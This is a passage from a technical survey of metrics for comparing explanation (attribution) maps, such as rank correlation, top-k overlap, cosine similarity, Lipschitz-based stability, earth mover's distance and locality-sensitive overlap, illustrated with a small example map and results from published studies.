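In *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) still expect methods to agree and attribute the disagreement to the rank correlation coefficient. They argue that a trained model can have only one importance ranking for a given decision, so if methods disagree, at least one must be wrong. The flat function from the first section is a counterexample, because the gradient and integrated gradients differ there but are both correct, since they measure different things.

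Their criticism of tau does not depend on that assumption. In their example, two methods explain why a model rates a seven-word film review as positive. Both give nearly all the weight to "great", with scores of 1.00 and 0.80. The other six words score 0.01 to 0.06 in one map and in reverse order in the other, as with the reversed background earlier. Tau is −0.43, but Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relationship between the two maps' scores is to a straight line, is 0.99.

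Jukić and colleagues then compared four methods on the full test sets of four datasets, again with a recurrent network and DistilBERT. Pearson correlation was consistently higher than tau, which they took as a sign that tau was penalising trivial differences in rank. But the two coefficients have different scales. For two normally distributed variables with a Pearson correlation of r, tau equals (2/π) × arcsin(r), which is smaller than r for every positive r below 1, even if there is no noise among the low scores. Attribution scores are not normally distributed, so this can only be a rough guide. The table applies it to their results for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients on the recurrent network:

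| Dataset | Pearson correlation | tau expected from it | tau measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ (subjective or objective sentences) | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| SST (single sentences from film reviews) | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| TREC (questions) | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

On the first two datasets, the difference in scale accounts for the whole gap. On the last two, tau is lower than expected, perhaps because of disagreement about unimportant words. Pearson correlation between the same two methods was also low on DistilBERT, at 0.20 to 0.27. Neely and colleagues report similar results with Spearman and Pearson correlations.

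The choice of coefficient can still change a conclusion. Jukić and colleagues tested whether a training penalty that pushes the internal representations of a text's words apart would make explanation methods agree more. For the recurrent network on SUBJ, average agreement rose from 0.66 to 0.70 by Pearson correlation but fell from 0.52 to 0.48 by tau. On IMDB, Pearson correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.64, while tau rose from 0.47 to 0.52. Measures can also disagree on images. *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021) compared attention weights with importance scores on 10,000 test images. For most of them, tau was about 0.05, while cosine similarity, which measures the angle between the maps as vectors, was above 0.7.

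Ranks also have the advantage of not depending on the units of the scores. This matters because nearly all the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed thought raw scores were not comparable between methods. Ranks are also insensitive to outliers. If the strongest pixel in the example map rose from 9 to 900, rho and tau would still be 1, whereas a single extreme score can largely determine a Pearson correlation. Mikriukov and colleagues chose ranks for tables with 7 to 16 columns partly because ranks do not depend on scale. With so few features, a person might read the whole ranking, and most pairs are worth counting, whereas in a 200-word review most pairs consist of two words that hardly matter.

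### Giving the top of the ranking more weight

A compromise is to keep using ranks but to give the top places more influence. Weighted tau does this by giving each pair of features a weight:

weighted tau = (weight of concordant pairs − weight of discordant pairs) / weight of all pairs

The weight of a pair can be, for example, the sum of its two scores in the first map. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) uses attention scores as the weights and compares attention with how much information the model's internal states preserve about the output. The weighted tau is 0.80 or higher for several model designs. These values cannot be compared with Jain and Wallace's, because both the weights and the measured quantities differ.

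Rank-biased overlap takes top-k overlap as its starting point. If A(k) is the overlap at a given k, then

RBO = (1 − p) × (A(1) + p × A(2) + p² × A(3) + ...)

The parameter p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more weight on the top places. With p = 0.5, A(1) gets half of the total weight, A(2) a quarter and A(3) an eighth. For the lists A, B, C and B, A, C, the overlap is 0 at k = 1 and 1 from k = 2 onwards, so RBO is 0.5. If the second list is A, C, B instead, the overlap is 1 at k = 1, 0.5 at k = 2 and 1 from k = 3 onwards, so RBO is 0.875. Plain top-3 overlap is 1 in both cases.

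The table shows both metrics on the example map. Weighted tau weights each pair by the sum of its two original scores, and RBO treats the overlap beyond k = 25 as 1.

| Version | tau | Weighted tau | RBO, p = 0.5 | RBO, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed background | −0.54 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Near shift | 0.54 | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Far shift | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Rescaled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
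| Chance level | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.37 |

Both weighted metrics score the reversed background as a minor change. Weighted tau and RBO with p = 0.9 still score the far shift higher than the near one, because background pixels retain some influence. With p = 0.5 this influence nearly vanishes, but RBO then depends very little on anything below the first few places. An RBO of 0.5 also means very different things at the two settings, because the chance level is 0.37 with p = 0.9 and 0.08 with p = 0.5.

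Burger and colleagues set p separately for each dataset, so that 90 or 95 per cent of the weight falls on the top two, three or five words. For 95 per cent on the top three, p is about 0.5. The RBO formula uses only each feature's place in the ranking, not the size of its score, although Burger and colleagues say it takes size into account. Like plain overlap, RBO would therefore stay at 1 if the bar in the example map faded almost to the level of the background.

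### Why p-values say little

Software usually reports a p-value with a rank correlation. This is the probability of a correlation at least as strong if the two maps were unrelated. For unrelated rankings, the standard deviation of rho is 1/√(n − 1). With 51,529 pixels, any correlation beyond about ±0.009 is therefore significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and almost any two maps will exceed that threshold.

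Jain and Wallace's results show how strongly significance depends on text length. On news articles averaging 761 words, the mean tau between attention and gradients was only 0.20, but it was significant for 99 per cent of the articles. On film-review sentences averaging 19 words, the mean tau was about twice as high, yet only 58 to 59 per cent of the values were significant. Jain and Wallace attribute this difference to sample size. The tau required for significance falls from roughly 0.33 for a 19-word text to about 0.05 for a 761-word text.

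For images, the p-value is usually wrong as well as uninformative. The test assumes that pixels are independent, but neighbouring pixels tend to have similar scores. In an extreme case, a Grad-CAM map with 196 scores is enlarged to 227 by 227 pixels, and the software treats it as 51,529 observations and reports a rho of 0.01 as significant. With 196 independent scores, the threshold for significance would be 0.14, and even those 196 are probably not independent.

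Even a correct p-value would not show whether two maps agree more than maps of unrelated images do. Maps of two different photographs can correlate significantly just because both have their high scores near the centre. As with top-k overlap, the average correlation between such maps is a more useful baseline.

### One name, several formulas

Papers that report a "rank correlation" do not always compute the same thing. Sinha and colleagues replace every negative rho with zero before averaging. They argue that negative values make no sense when only differences in rank matter, and can spuriously lower the average. But unrelated maps average zero only because negative values offset positive ones. After the replacement, two unrelated rankings of 19 words score about 0.09 on average, and two unrelated rankings of five words score 0.21. The reversed background, with a rho of −0.36, would score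 0.

Burger and colleagues also set negative values to zero, but they compute rho on only the top k words and subtract the result from 1, so that a higher number means a bigger change. For their shortest texts, k is 2. Two words can only keep their order or swap, so if both top words remain after the attack, the measure is either 0 or 1. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), which compares explanations of text summaries, computes rho over a selected set of features. This removes much of the influence of unimportant features if the set contains only important ones, but the result can't be compared with a rho over the whole text.

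A printed formula may also differ from the calculation behind the results. Mikriukov and colleagues define C and D as counts over all pairs (i, j) without requiring i to be smaller than j. Anyone who programmed this formula literally would count every pair twice and get values twice as large, so two identical rankings would have a tau of 2 instead of 1. The published results are not affected, because they were calculated with SciPy.

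## Correlation and distance between the scores themselves

Top-3 overlap, rho and tau would all still be 1 if the bar's scores in the example map fell to 0.25, 0.24 and 0.23. Metrics that use the scores themselves would change. Pearson correlation, for example, would drop to 0.58.

Suppose feature i has the score aᵢ in one map and bᵢ in the other, and the maps have the mean scores ā and b̄. The usual metrics are:

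- Pearson correlation = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)
- cosine similarity = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²)
- L1 distance = Σ|aᵢ − bᵢ|
- L2 distance = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²
- mean squared distance = Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / n

Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity of the two maps after subtracting each map's mean. Both lie between −1 and 1. The distances are 0 for identical maps and have no upper limit. The metrics also differ in how they respond to rescaling and to adding a constant:

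| | Doubling one map | Adding 1 to every score in one map | Adding 1 to every score in both maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Cosine similarity | No effect | Changes | Changes |
| L1, L2 and mean squared distance | Change | Change | No effect |

Two unrelated maps have a Pearson correlation of 0 on average. Their cosine similarity is higher if neither map has negative scores, which is always true after taking absolute values. If the scores are absolute values of normally distributed numbers, the average cosine similarity is about 2/π, or 0.64. In the previous section, attention weights and importance scores had cosine similarities above 0.7, while tau was only about 0.05. Those similarities may therefore not be far above chance.

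### A few large scores decide the result

| Version | Pearson | Cosine | L1 | L2 | Mean squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed background | 0.999 | 0.999 | 2.4 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Near shift | −0.14 | 0.03 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 15.1 |
| Far shift | −0.13 | 0.04 | 47.2 | 19.4 | 15.0 |
| Rescaled | 1 | 1 | 26.5 | 13.9 | 7.8 |

The bar makes up 90 per cent of the sum of the scores but 99.8 per cent of the sum of their squares, so it almost completely determines every metric that multiplies or squares scores. Reversing the background lowered rho to −0.36 but hardly changes these metrics.

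The results resemble top-k overlap because cosine similarity would equal it if the top k pixels in each map all had the same score and the rest had 0. Pearson correlation would then equal the overlap corrected for chance. For three pixels out of 25 with none in common, the corrected overlap is −0.12/0.88, or −0.14.

None of these metrics uses pixel positions. As with rank correlation, the far shift even scores as slightly closer to the original than the near shift.

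A single pixel that scores very high in both maps can also hide a large change elsewhere. If the top left pixel scored 100 in both maps, the Pearson correlation between the original and the near shift would be 0.98 instead of −0.14, even though the whole bar would still have moved.

Doubling the map produces an L2 distance of 13.9, about 70 per cent of the distance for moving the bar. Researchers can remove this effect of scale by dividing each map by its sum first. The doubled map then has a distance of 0 from the original, and the near shift has an L1 distance of 1.78 out of a possible 2.

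Even after this step, L2 distance depends on how concentrated the scores are. Suppose two maps have no important features in common. The L2 distance between them is 1.41 if each map puts all its weight on one feature, but 0.14 if each spreads its weight evenly over 100 features. The L1 distance is 2 in both cases.

This matters for Popoola and Sheppard (2026), who in *MESD* test whether a model's explanations are equally stable for different groups, such as Black women and white men. They scale each map so that its absolute scores add up to 1, perturb the input slightly, and convert the L2 distance d between the two maps into a stability score of 1/(1 + d). They expect highly inconsistent explanations to score close to 0, but with this scaling d cannot exceed 2, so the score cannot fall below 0.33. Even the near shift would score 0.58. A group whose explanations rest on a few features could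 also look less stable than one whose explanations are spread over many.

### Similar scores with different top features

Two maps can be a small distance apart and still have different top features. Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (2024), give an example with six features that score 1.2, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. In one altered map, the second score drops to 0.3 and the fourth rises to 0.7. The L2 distance from the original is 0.58, and the fourth feature replaces the second in the top three. Another altered map, with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, is slightly further away, at 0.60, but has the same top three as the original. The paper also shows this effect on an image, where the map closer in L2 distance shared 36 per cent of its top 50 pixels with the original and the more distant one shared 92 per cent.

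Chen and colleagues argue that researchers should instead look at the gap between the scores of features inside and outside the top k. The top set cannot change until the gap between two such features shrinks to zero, so the change in the input must be at least

gap between the two scores / fastest rate at which the gap can shrink

In the example map, the third and fourth highest scores differ by 6.78, and the fourth and fifth differ by 0.01. If both gaps could shrink at the same rate, it would take an input change 678 times as large to alter the top three pixels as to alter the top four.

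The gap also determines how small the L2 distance must be to guarantee the same top features. One feature can overtake another only if the L2 distance between the maps is at least the gap divided by √2. This threshold is 4.79 for the top three features of the example map, but 0.007 for the top four. Readers therefore need both the L2 distance and the gap to tell whether the top features could have changed.

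Chen and colleagues turn the gap into a metric called thickness. It averages the gap along the line from the original input to a perturbed one, then over many perturbed inputs and over all pairs with one feature inside the top k and one outside. For a network trained by their own method on the COMPAS data, thickness correlated at 0.89 with the number of steps an attacker needed to swap the first such pair, compared with 0.06 for a measure of how fast the map changes with the input.

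They also compared two attacks on ordinarily trained models, one that maximised the mean squared distance between the maps and one that tried to close the gaps. On a brain-network dataset, top-50 overlap was 0.81 after the distance attack and 0.46 after the gap attack. On COMPAS, the corresponding top-8 overlaps were 0.997 and 0.84. Testing with only the distance attack would have made the top features look much safer than they were. But on retinal scans, where the explanation scored a network's internal neurons, the distance attack did more damage to eight of the nine models they compared.

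The same discrepancy appears without an attacker. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) trained models to recognise attacks in the network traffic of internet-connected devices, using 39 features, then slightly perturbed nine traffic statistics. The study kept only perturbations that left the predicted class unchanged and moved the model's confidence by at most 0.05. For XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees, the median cosine similarity between SHAP maps before and after perturbation was 0.997. But the median Jaccard index for the top five features was 0.667, which means that one of the five had been replaced (an overlap of 0.8).

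These two numbers are compatible. The feature that dropped out was probably one of the weaker of the five, and swapping a weak feature hardly changes the angle between the maps. But a security analyst who reads the five features would see a different list.

Tolay's results also show how much the choice of average matters. A single decision tree had the highest median cosine similarity of the three tree-based models, at 0.9998. When he averaged over the perturbations of each traffic record and then over the records, the tree scored 0.954, no better than XGBoost's 0.955. Its mean was lower because the tree's maps barely changed for harmless traffic (0.999) but changed much more for attacks (0.909), which are the cases an analyst would want explained.

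### Cosine similarity in place of Kendall's tau

Researchers who train models to have stable maps need a metric that an optimiser can improve in small steps. Kendall's tau is unsuitable because it stays constant until two scores swap places and then jumps. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (Wang and Kong, 2022) proposes using cosine similarity instead and gives a theorem to justify it.

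The theorem compares an original map Y, whose positive scores are random, with two altered maps X and X′, which have no negative scores. It assumes that a series of steps turns X into X′, that each step either swaps two scores or shrinks one, and that no step raises the cosine similarity with Y. Under these conditions, the average tau with Y is at least as high for X as for X′.

Swapping two scores in X lowers its cosine similarity to Y only if X and Y ranked those two features in the same order. The swap reverses their order in X, so a concordant pair becomes discordant. Other pairs may change too, but on average the swap does not raise Kendall's tau.

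The theorem describes an average and does not apply to any particular pair of maps. The reversed background has a cosine similarity of 0.999 and a tau of −0.54, while the near shift has a cosine similarity of 0.03 and a tau of 0.54. The assumption about the steps is also hard to check. In simulations with up to 10 features, Wang and Kong found a suitable series at least 80 per cent of the time. They note that the number of possible series grows rapidly with the number of features, but this does not prove that a suitable one exists for a map with thousands of pixels.

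Their experiments give the idea some practical support. Three altered maps with the same L1 distance from the original had very different values of tau, and cosine similarity followed these differences. They also added a cosine term to TRADES, a method for training networks to resist adversarial images, and then attacked the maps. The table shows tau after the attack, including a version with a Pearson term instead:

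| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| TRADES with a Pearson term | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| TRADES with a cosine term | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The cosine term helped a lot on two datasets but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. Adding it to a more basic form of adversarial training slightly lowered tau on MNIST, from 0.18 to 0.16.

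Wang and Kong also object that Pearson correlation is unstable when a map is nearly flat. Subtracting the mean leaves only tiny differences, which a tiny change can reverse. The maps (1.00, 1.01, 1.02) and (1.02, 1.01, 1.00) have a Pearson correlation of −1, although their L2 distance is only 0.03. If a map is completely flat, Pearson correlation is undefined.

Cosine similarity has the opposite problem, because it is close to 1 for any two nearly flat maps with positive scores. For the same two maps it is 0.9999. Adding 10 to every score in the example map and in the near shift would raise their cosine similarity from 0.03 to 0.94 but leave their Pearson correlation at −0.14. So cosine similarity is the safer choice only if small differences on top of a large common value are noise.

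### Dividing the change in the map by the change in the input

A large change in a map is less surprising after a large change in the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, therefore divide one by the other. If g(x) is the map for input x, and ‖v‖ is the L2 length of v, their local Lipschitz estimate is

the largest value of ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

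over all inputs x′ within a small distance ε of x. A higher value means a less stable map. The name comes from Lipschitz continuity, a mathematical condition that limits how fast a function can change.

Finding the largest value requires a search. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP because these are slow. The search can miss the largest value, so the result is a lower bound. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, they instead took the largest ratio between x and nearby examples in the test set. They found that most methods were not robust. In one case, the model gave a photograph and its altered copy almost the same probability of showing a bull mastiff (0.7308 and 0.7307), but the gradient maps looked very different.

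The ratio can grow without limit as the two points approach each other. The gradient of the function from the first section drops from 1 to 0 at the bend at x = 1, so the ratio is 1/0.02, or 50, between x = 0.99 and x = 1.01, and 500 between x = 0.999 and x = 1.001. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, have many such bends.

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) avoids this with max-sensitivity, which leaves out the division:

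max-sensitivity = the largest value of ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ over all x′ within distance r of x

For the function with the bend, max-sensitivity is 1 for any radius that reaches across x = 1. It is finite whenever the scores are bounded, but it depends on r, so two values are comparable only if they use the same radius. Lowering sensitivity need not push a method towards a constant map with no information about the model, an objection the paper also discusses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that averaging a map over nearby inputs lowers max-sensitivity and, under certain conditions, does not increase infidelity.

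Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, raise a different objection. Dividing by the change in the input assumes that the model treats similar inputs similarly. They show a small network that assigns an input and its perturbed copies to the same class, although its internal representations of some copies resemble those of the other class. If the model reaches its answer differently, the explanation should change too. They propose three metrics with the same numerator:

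- Relative input stability = the largest value of ‖(g(x) − g(x′)) / g(x)‖ / ‖(x − x′) / x‖
- Relative representation stability replaces x and x′ in the denominator with the network's internal representations of them.
- Relative output stability has ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ as its denominator, where h(x) is the vector of class scores before the model converts them into probabilities.

The divisions inside the norms apply to each feature separately, and a small minimum value keeps the whole denominator away from zero. Despite the names, higher values mean less stability. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) still presents these three as the main extensions of the Lipschitz ratio.

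Relative changes allow comparisons between methods whose scores differ in size, but they give too much influence to unimportant features. In the reversed background, the pixel that goes from 0.01 to 0.22 changes by 2,100 per cent, and the numerator for the whole map is 24.4. If the bar fades almost to the level of the background, no pixel changes by more than 100 per cent, and the numerator is only 1.7. A change that nobody would notice therefore counts as 14 times as large as the fading of the only important object. If a feature scores exactly 0 in the original map, the numerator is undefined.

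### Why the values have no common scale

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that no single value of their estimate is ideal and that they use it only to compare methods. The size of the estimate depends on the size of the model's outputs. Suppose we double all the class scores in a network's last layer. The predicted classes stay the same, but simple gradients and integrated gradients both double. The metrics respond in three different ways:

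| Metric | Effect of doubling the class scores |
|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Doubles |
| Max-sensitivity | Doubles |
| Relative input stability | No effect |
| Relative representation stability | No effect |
| Relative output stability | Halves |

By the Lipschitz estimate, the explanations have become half as stable, and by relative output stability they have become twice as stable.

A theorem in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) shows the same dependence for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The Lipschitz ratio of its maps is at most

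largest gradient of the model / (2σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A model with gradients twice as steep has a limit twice as high, and doubling the noise halves the limit.

The Lipschitz estimate also depends on the units of the input. Some researchers store pixel values from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255. Switching to the larger range without otherwise changing the model makes every gradient 255 times smaller and every input distance 255 times larger, so the estimate for simple gradients falls by a factor of 65,025. Integrated gradients scores stay the same, so their estimate falls only by a factor of 255. Even a comparison between two methods on one model can therefore depend on the pixel range.

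Relative representation stability avoids both problems but depends on the network's architecture. If every unit in a layer changes by 1 per cent, the denominator is 0.1 for a layer with 100 units and 0.2 for a layer with 400, so the same explanation looks twice as stable with the wider layer.

For similar reasons, values of the three relative metrics are not comparable with each other. Agarwal and colleagues report that relative input stability always had a lower median than the other two, which they attribute to the input differences in its denominator. The lower median does not mean that explanations are more stable with respect to inputs. Their finding that SmoothGrad was the most stable method on average by the representation and output metrics is more useful, because it compares methods on the same models.

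Even the order of the methods may not carry over to another model. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) reports the L2 distance between maps of similar inputs for two networks trained on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 84 and 57 per cent. Integrated gradients came last on the more accurate network and fourth on the less accurate one. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues conclude that the metric partly measures how well the network was trained. That is plausible, but a method may also really be more stable on one network than another.

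Their alternative averages the L2 distance between the maps, using only images for which the model's score for the predicted class stays within a fixed range. This produced the same order of methods on accurate and inaccurate networks. But the distances still grow with the size of the attribution scores, and the fixed range is stricter for a model with larger outputs.

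## Metrics that take account of where pixels are

None of the metrics so far gives the near shift of the example map a higher similarity score than the far shift. Top-3 overlap is 0 for both, and rank correlation, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity are higher for the far shift. These metrics compare each pixel only with the pixel in the same place, so shuffling the pixels of both maps in the same way would leave every score unchanged.

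### Centre-of-mass shift

The simplest remedy is to reduce each map to a single point. Ghorbani and colleagues compute the centre of mass, which is the average position of the pixels, weighted by their scores:

centre = Σaᵢpᵢ / Σaᵢ

Here aᵢ is the score of pixel i and pᵢ is its position (row and column). The centre-of-mass shift is the straight-line distance between the centres of the two maps.

In the example map, the columns have total scores of 0.66, 24.25, 0.57, 0.52 and 0.53, so the centre of mass lies at column 2.10. The near shift moves it to column 2.99 and the far shift to column 4.76. The centre-of-mass shifts are 0.89 and 2.67 pixels, slightly less than 1 and 3, because the background holds a tenth of the total and mostly stays in place.

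Ghorbani and colleagues also designed an attack that moves a heatmap's centre of mass as far as possible. It lowered top-1000 overlap and rank correlation about as much as their top-k attack did, but changed the heatmaps more visibly. They found, apparently by eye, that the centre-of-mass shift matched the visible change best of their three metrics. Random-sign perturbation, which moves every pixel value up or down by the same small amount, hardly altered the overall shape of their maps, despite the low top-1000 overlap.

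However, a map's centre can stay in place even when all its important pixels move. If a bar in column 3 splits into two halves, one in column 1 and the other in column 5, the centre stays in column 3 and the shift is 0.

Faint background scores also make the metric less sensitive to where the high scores are. If the bar in the example map scored only 0.25, 0.24 and 0.23, moving it three pixels to the right would shift the centre by 0.28 pixels. In the extreme case, two unrelated maps of pure noise would both have their centres almost exactly in the middle of the picture. On a 227 by 227 photograph, the centres would usually be less than a pixel apart.

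Negative scores can put the centre outside the picture. With a score of 3 in column 1 and −2 in column 5, for example, the formula gives column −7. Ghorbani and colleagues avoid this by taking absolute values first.

### Earth mover's distance

Earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, compares the whole maps. *The Effect of Distortions on the Prediction of Visual Attention* (2016) describes it as the minimum cost of turning one pile of dirt into another. Each map is first divided by its total, so that both piles contain the same amount. Then

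EMD = the smallest possible value of Σfᵢⱼdᵢⱼ

where fᵢⱼ is the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. The amounts leaving a pixel must add up to its score in the first map, and the amounts arriving must add up to its score in the second.

For the bar that splits in two, half of the total moves two pixels left and half moves two pixels right. The average distance moved is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 pixels, so this metric shows the change that the centre of mass does not.

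If all the scores lie in one row, there is a shortcut, which *Visual DNA* (2023) uses to compare histograms of neuron activity. We add up the scores from left to right in each map and then sum the absolute differences between the running totals:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total before the split | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Running total after the split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
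| Difference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The differences again add up to 2.

On the example map, the two metrics give nearly the same results, in pixels:

| Version | Centre-of-mass shift | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed background | 0.03 | less than 0.06 |
| Near shift | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Far shift | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Rescaled | 0 | 0 |

In general, earth mover's distance is at least as large as the centre-of-mass shift. They are equal for the two shifts because everything that has to move can move in the same direction.

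Dividing by the totals removes any difference in scale. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) gives a version of the formula for unequal totals, which adds a penalty equal to the difference between the totals times the largest distance in the picture. If we applied it to the raw scores of the example map, doubling every score would produce a value of 150, compared with 71 for the far shift. The penalty is zero if both maps are probability distributions, as they are in that paper.

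Earth mover's distance also requires non-negative scores, because it treats them as amounts of earth to be moved. Taking absolute values meets this requirement but hides changes of sign.

The main practical obstacle is computing time. Scores could move between about 2.7 billion pairs of pixels in two maps of a 227 by 227 photograph, and the usual exact algorithms take time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of pixels. Shrinking both maps by a factor of four in each direction reduces the number of pairs by a factor of 256, but makes shifts of a few pixels harder to detect.

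Researchers often use the metric to compare an explanation map with the pixels known to be important. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) does this on artificial images. It divides the cost by the largest distance between two pixels and subtracts the result from 1, so a higher score is better. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) skips the subtraction, so a lower score is better. Both call the result EMD. The near shift would score 0.84 by the first definition and 0.16 by the second.

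Dividing by the largest distance also makes high scores easy to get. Two maps, each with all its weight on one randomly chosen pixel, would score about 0.63 on average by the *XAI-TRIS* definition. On a 227 by 227 photograph, moving an object 30 pixels would still give a score of 0.91.

*What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016), which deals with models that predict where people look, notes that a map with widely spread scores usually does worse on earth mover's distance, because all the extra weight has to be moved to the correct places. But if both maps are spread evenly, little weight has to move far, so two unrelated maps of pure noise would have a small value for this distance, just as they have a small centre-of-mass shift.

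### Locality-sensitive overlap

Kamath and colleagues keep the idea of comparing the top k pixels but count near misses as matches. Their locality-sensitive metrics, called LENS, place a square window around each top pixel. The window reaches w pixels in every direction, so its side is 2w + 1 pixels long. If S is the top set of the original map, T is the top set of the altered map and N(S) is the set of all pixels inside the windows around S, then

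LENS recall = |T ∩ N(S)| / k

LENS precision = |S ∩ N(T)| / k

Recall is the share of new top pixels that lie close to an original one, and precision is the share of original top pixels that lie close to a new one. This reverses the usual meanings of the two words if we treat the original map as the correct answer. With w = 0, both equal top-k overlap.

The number before the name is the value of w. On the example map with k = 3, 1-LENS is 1 for the near shift and 0 for the far shift, whichever form we use. It is also 1 for the reversed background and the rescaled map. Most people would want these scores for a photograph. But w sets a sharp cutoff, just as k does. The far shift scores 0 with w = 2 and 1 with w = 3.

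1-LENS precision and recall can differ widely. Suppose the new top three pixels are the centre pixel of the grid and the two right-hand corners. All three pixels of the original bar are next to the centre pixel, so precision is 1. Only one of the three new pixels is next to the bar, so recall is 0.33.

Something similar seems to happen on real images. When Kamath and colleagues ran the top-k attack on MNIST digits, top-100 overlap between the integrated-gradients maps averaged 0.46 and 1-LENS precision averaged 0.94. They concluded from the high precision that the attack's changes are more local than researchers had thought. But recall averaged only 0.62, so on average 38 per cent of the new top pixels were neither on nor next to an original one.

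They also prove that LENS never falls as the window widens, because a wider window contains every pixel of a narrower one. LENS is therefore never lower than top-k overlap. They report that 1-LENS was higher than overlap on every dataset they tested, but since it could not have been lower, what matters is the size of the increase.

Because 1-LENS counts near misses as exact matches, small shifts can also add up without lowering the score at any step. If the bar moved from column 2 to column 5 one column at a time, 1-LENS would be 1 for each step but 0 for the whole move. When an image changes gradually, as in a video, the explanation could therefore drift across the picture while the score from one frame to the next stayed perfect.

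### Smoothing before rank correlation

For rank correlation, Kamath and colleagues replace each score with the average over its window and then compute Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau. On the example map, this works remarkably well:

| Version | rho | rho after smoothing with w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed background | −0.36 | 0.98 |
| Near shift | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Far shift | 0.77 | −0.50 |
| Rescaled | 1 | 1 |

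Smoothing reverses the order of the first three versions.

This success depends partly on the small size of the map. The bar falls within the windows of 15 of the 25 pixels, so it determines most of the smoothed ranking. In a large photograph, a small object would fall within only a small share of the windows, and the background would again dominate the ranking. Smoothing would still cancel some of the random noise there. When Kamath and colleagues attacked the maps, smoothing raised both correlations on all four datasets. Smoothing does not always raise correlations, however, since it lowers rho for the near shift.

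Kamath and colleagues also prove that smoothing never increases the L2 distance between two maps, so earlier upper bounds on how far simple gradients can move also hold for the smoothed maps. On the example map, both shifts have an L2 distance of 19.4 before smoothing. After smoothing, the distance is 5.4 for the near shift and 8.5 for the far one.

### Spreading out the top pixels

In one of their flower photographs, the top 1,000 pixels form a dense patch, and the top-k attack reduces the overlap to 0.14. With w = 2, LENS recall is 0.40 and precision is 0.62, which means that many of the important pixels have moved by more than two pixels.

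Kamath and colleagues blame the concentration of the top pixels as well as the metric. An image can have several important parts, but the top k pixels may all lie in one of them. They therefore propose choosing pixels that are spread out. Their algorithm takes the highest-scoring pixel, excludes the window around it, and repeats this with the remaining pixels until it has k. With this selection, 2-LENS recall for the same flower photograph rises to 0.95.

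They claim that the algorithm always finds the spread-out set with the highest total score. A row of four pixels with the scores 3, 4, 3 and 0 is a counterexample. With k = 2 and w = 1, the algorithm takes the 4, which excludes both 3s, and then has to take the 0, for a total of 4. The two 3s are far enough apart to be selected together, and they add up to 6. The metric can still be useful, but the pixels it selects are not necessarily the best summary of the map.

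The table shows their average results for ImageNet photographs and ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, under random-sign perturbation. The window has w = 3, and k is 1,000. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score back through the network one layer at a time. GradSHAP is a version of SHAP that uses gradients.

| Method | Top-k overlap | 3-LENS recall | 3-LENS recall with spread-out pixels |
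|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradients | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Input × gradient | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| GradSHAP | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| LRP | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Integrated gradients look fragile under faint noise when measured by overlap, but 71 per cent of the new top pixels are within three pixels of an original one, as measured by 3-LENS recall. Kamath and colleagues take such results as evidence that overlap exaggerates fragility, and 70 per cent of the answers in their survey of human viewers also fitted 3-LENS better. The order of the six methods is the same with and without the window (the first two columns) and changes only with the spread-out pixels.

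### How much of the rise is chance

A wider window makes accidental matches more likely. Suppose the top pixels of both maps are scattered independently, and ignore the borders of the picture. A given top pixel has no match if none of the (2w + 1)² pixels in its window belongs to the other top set. Each of them is outside that set with a probability of 1 − k/n, so

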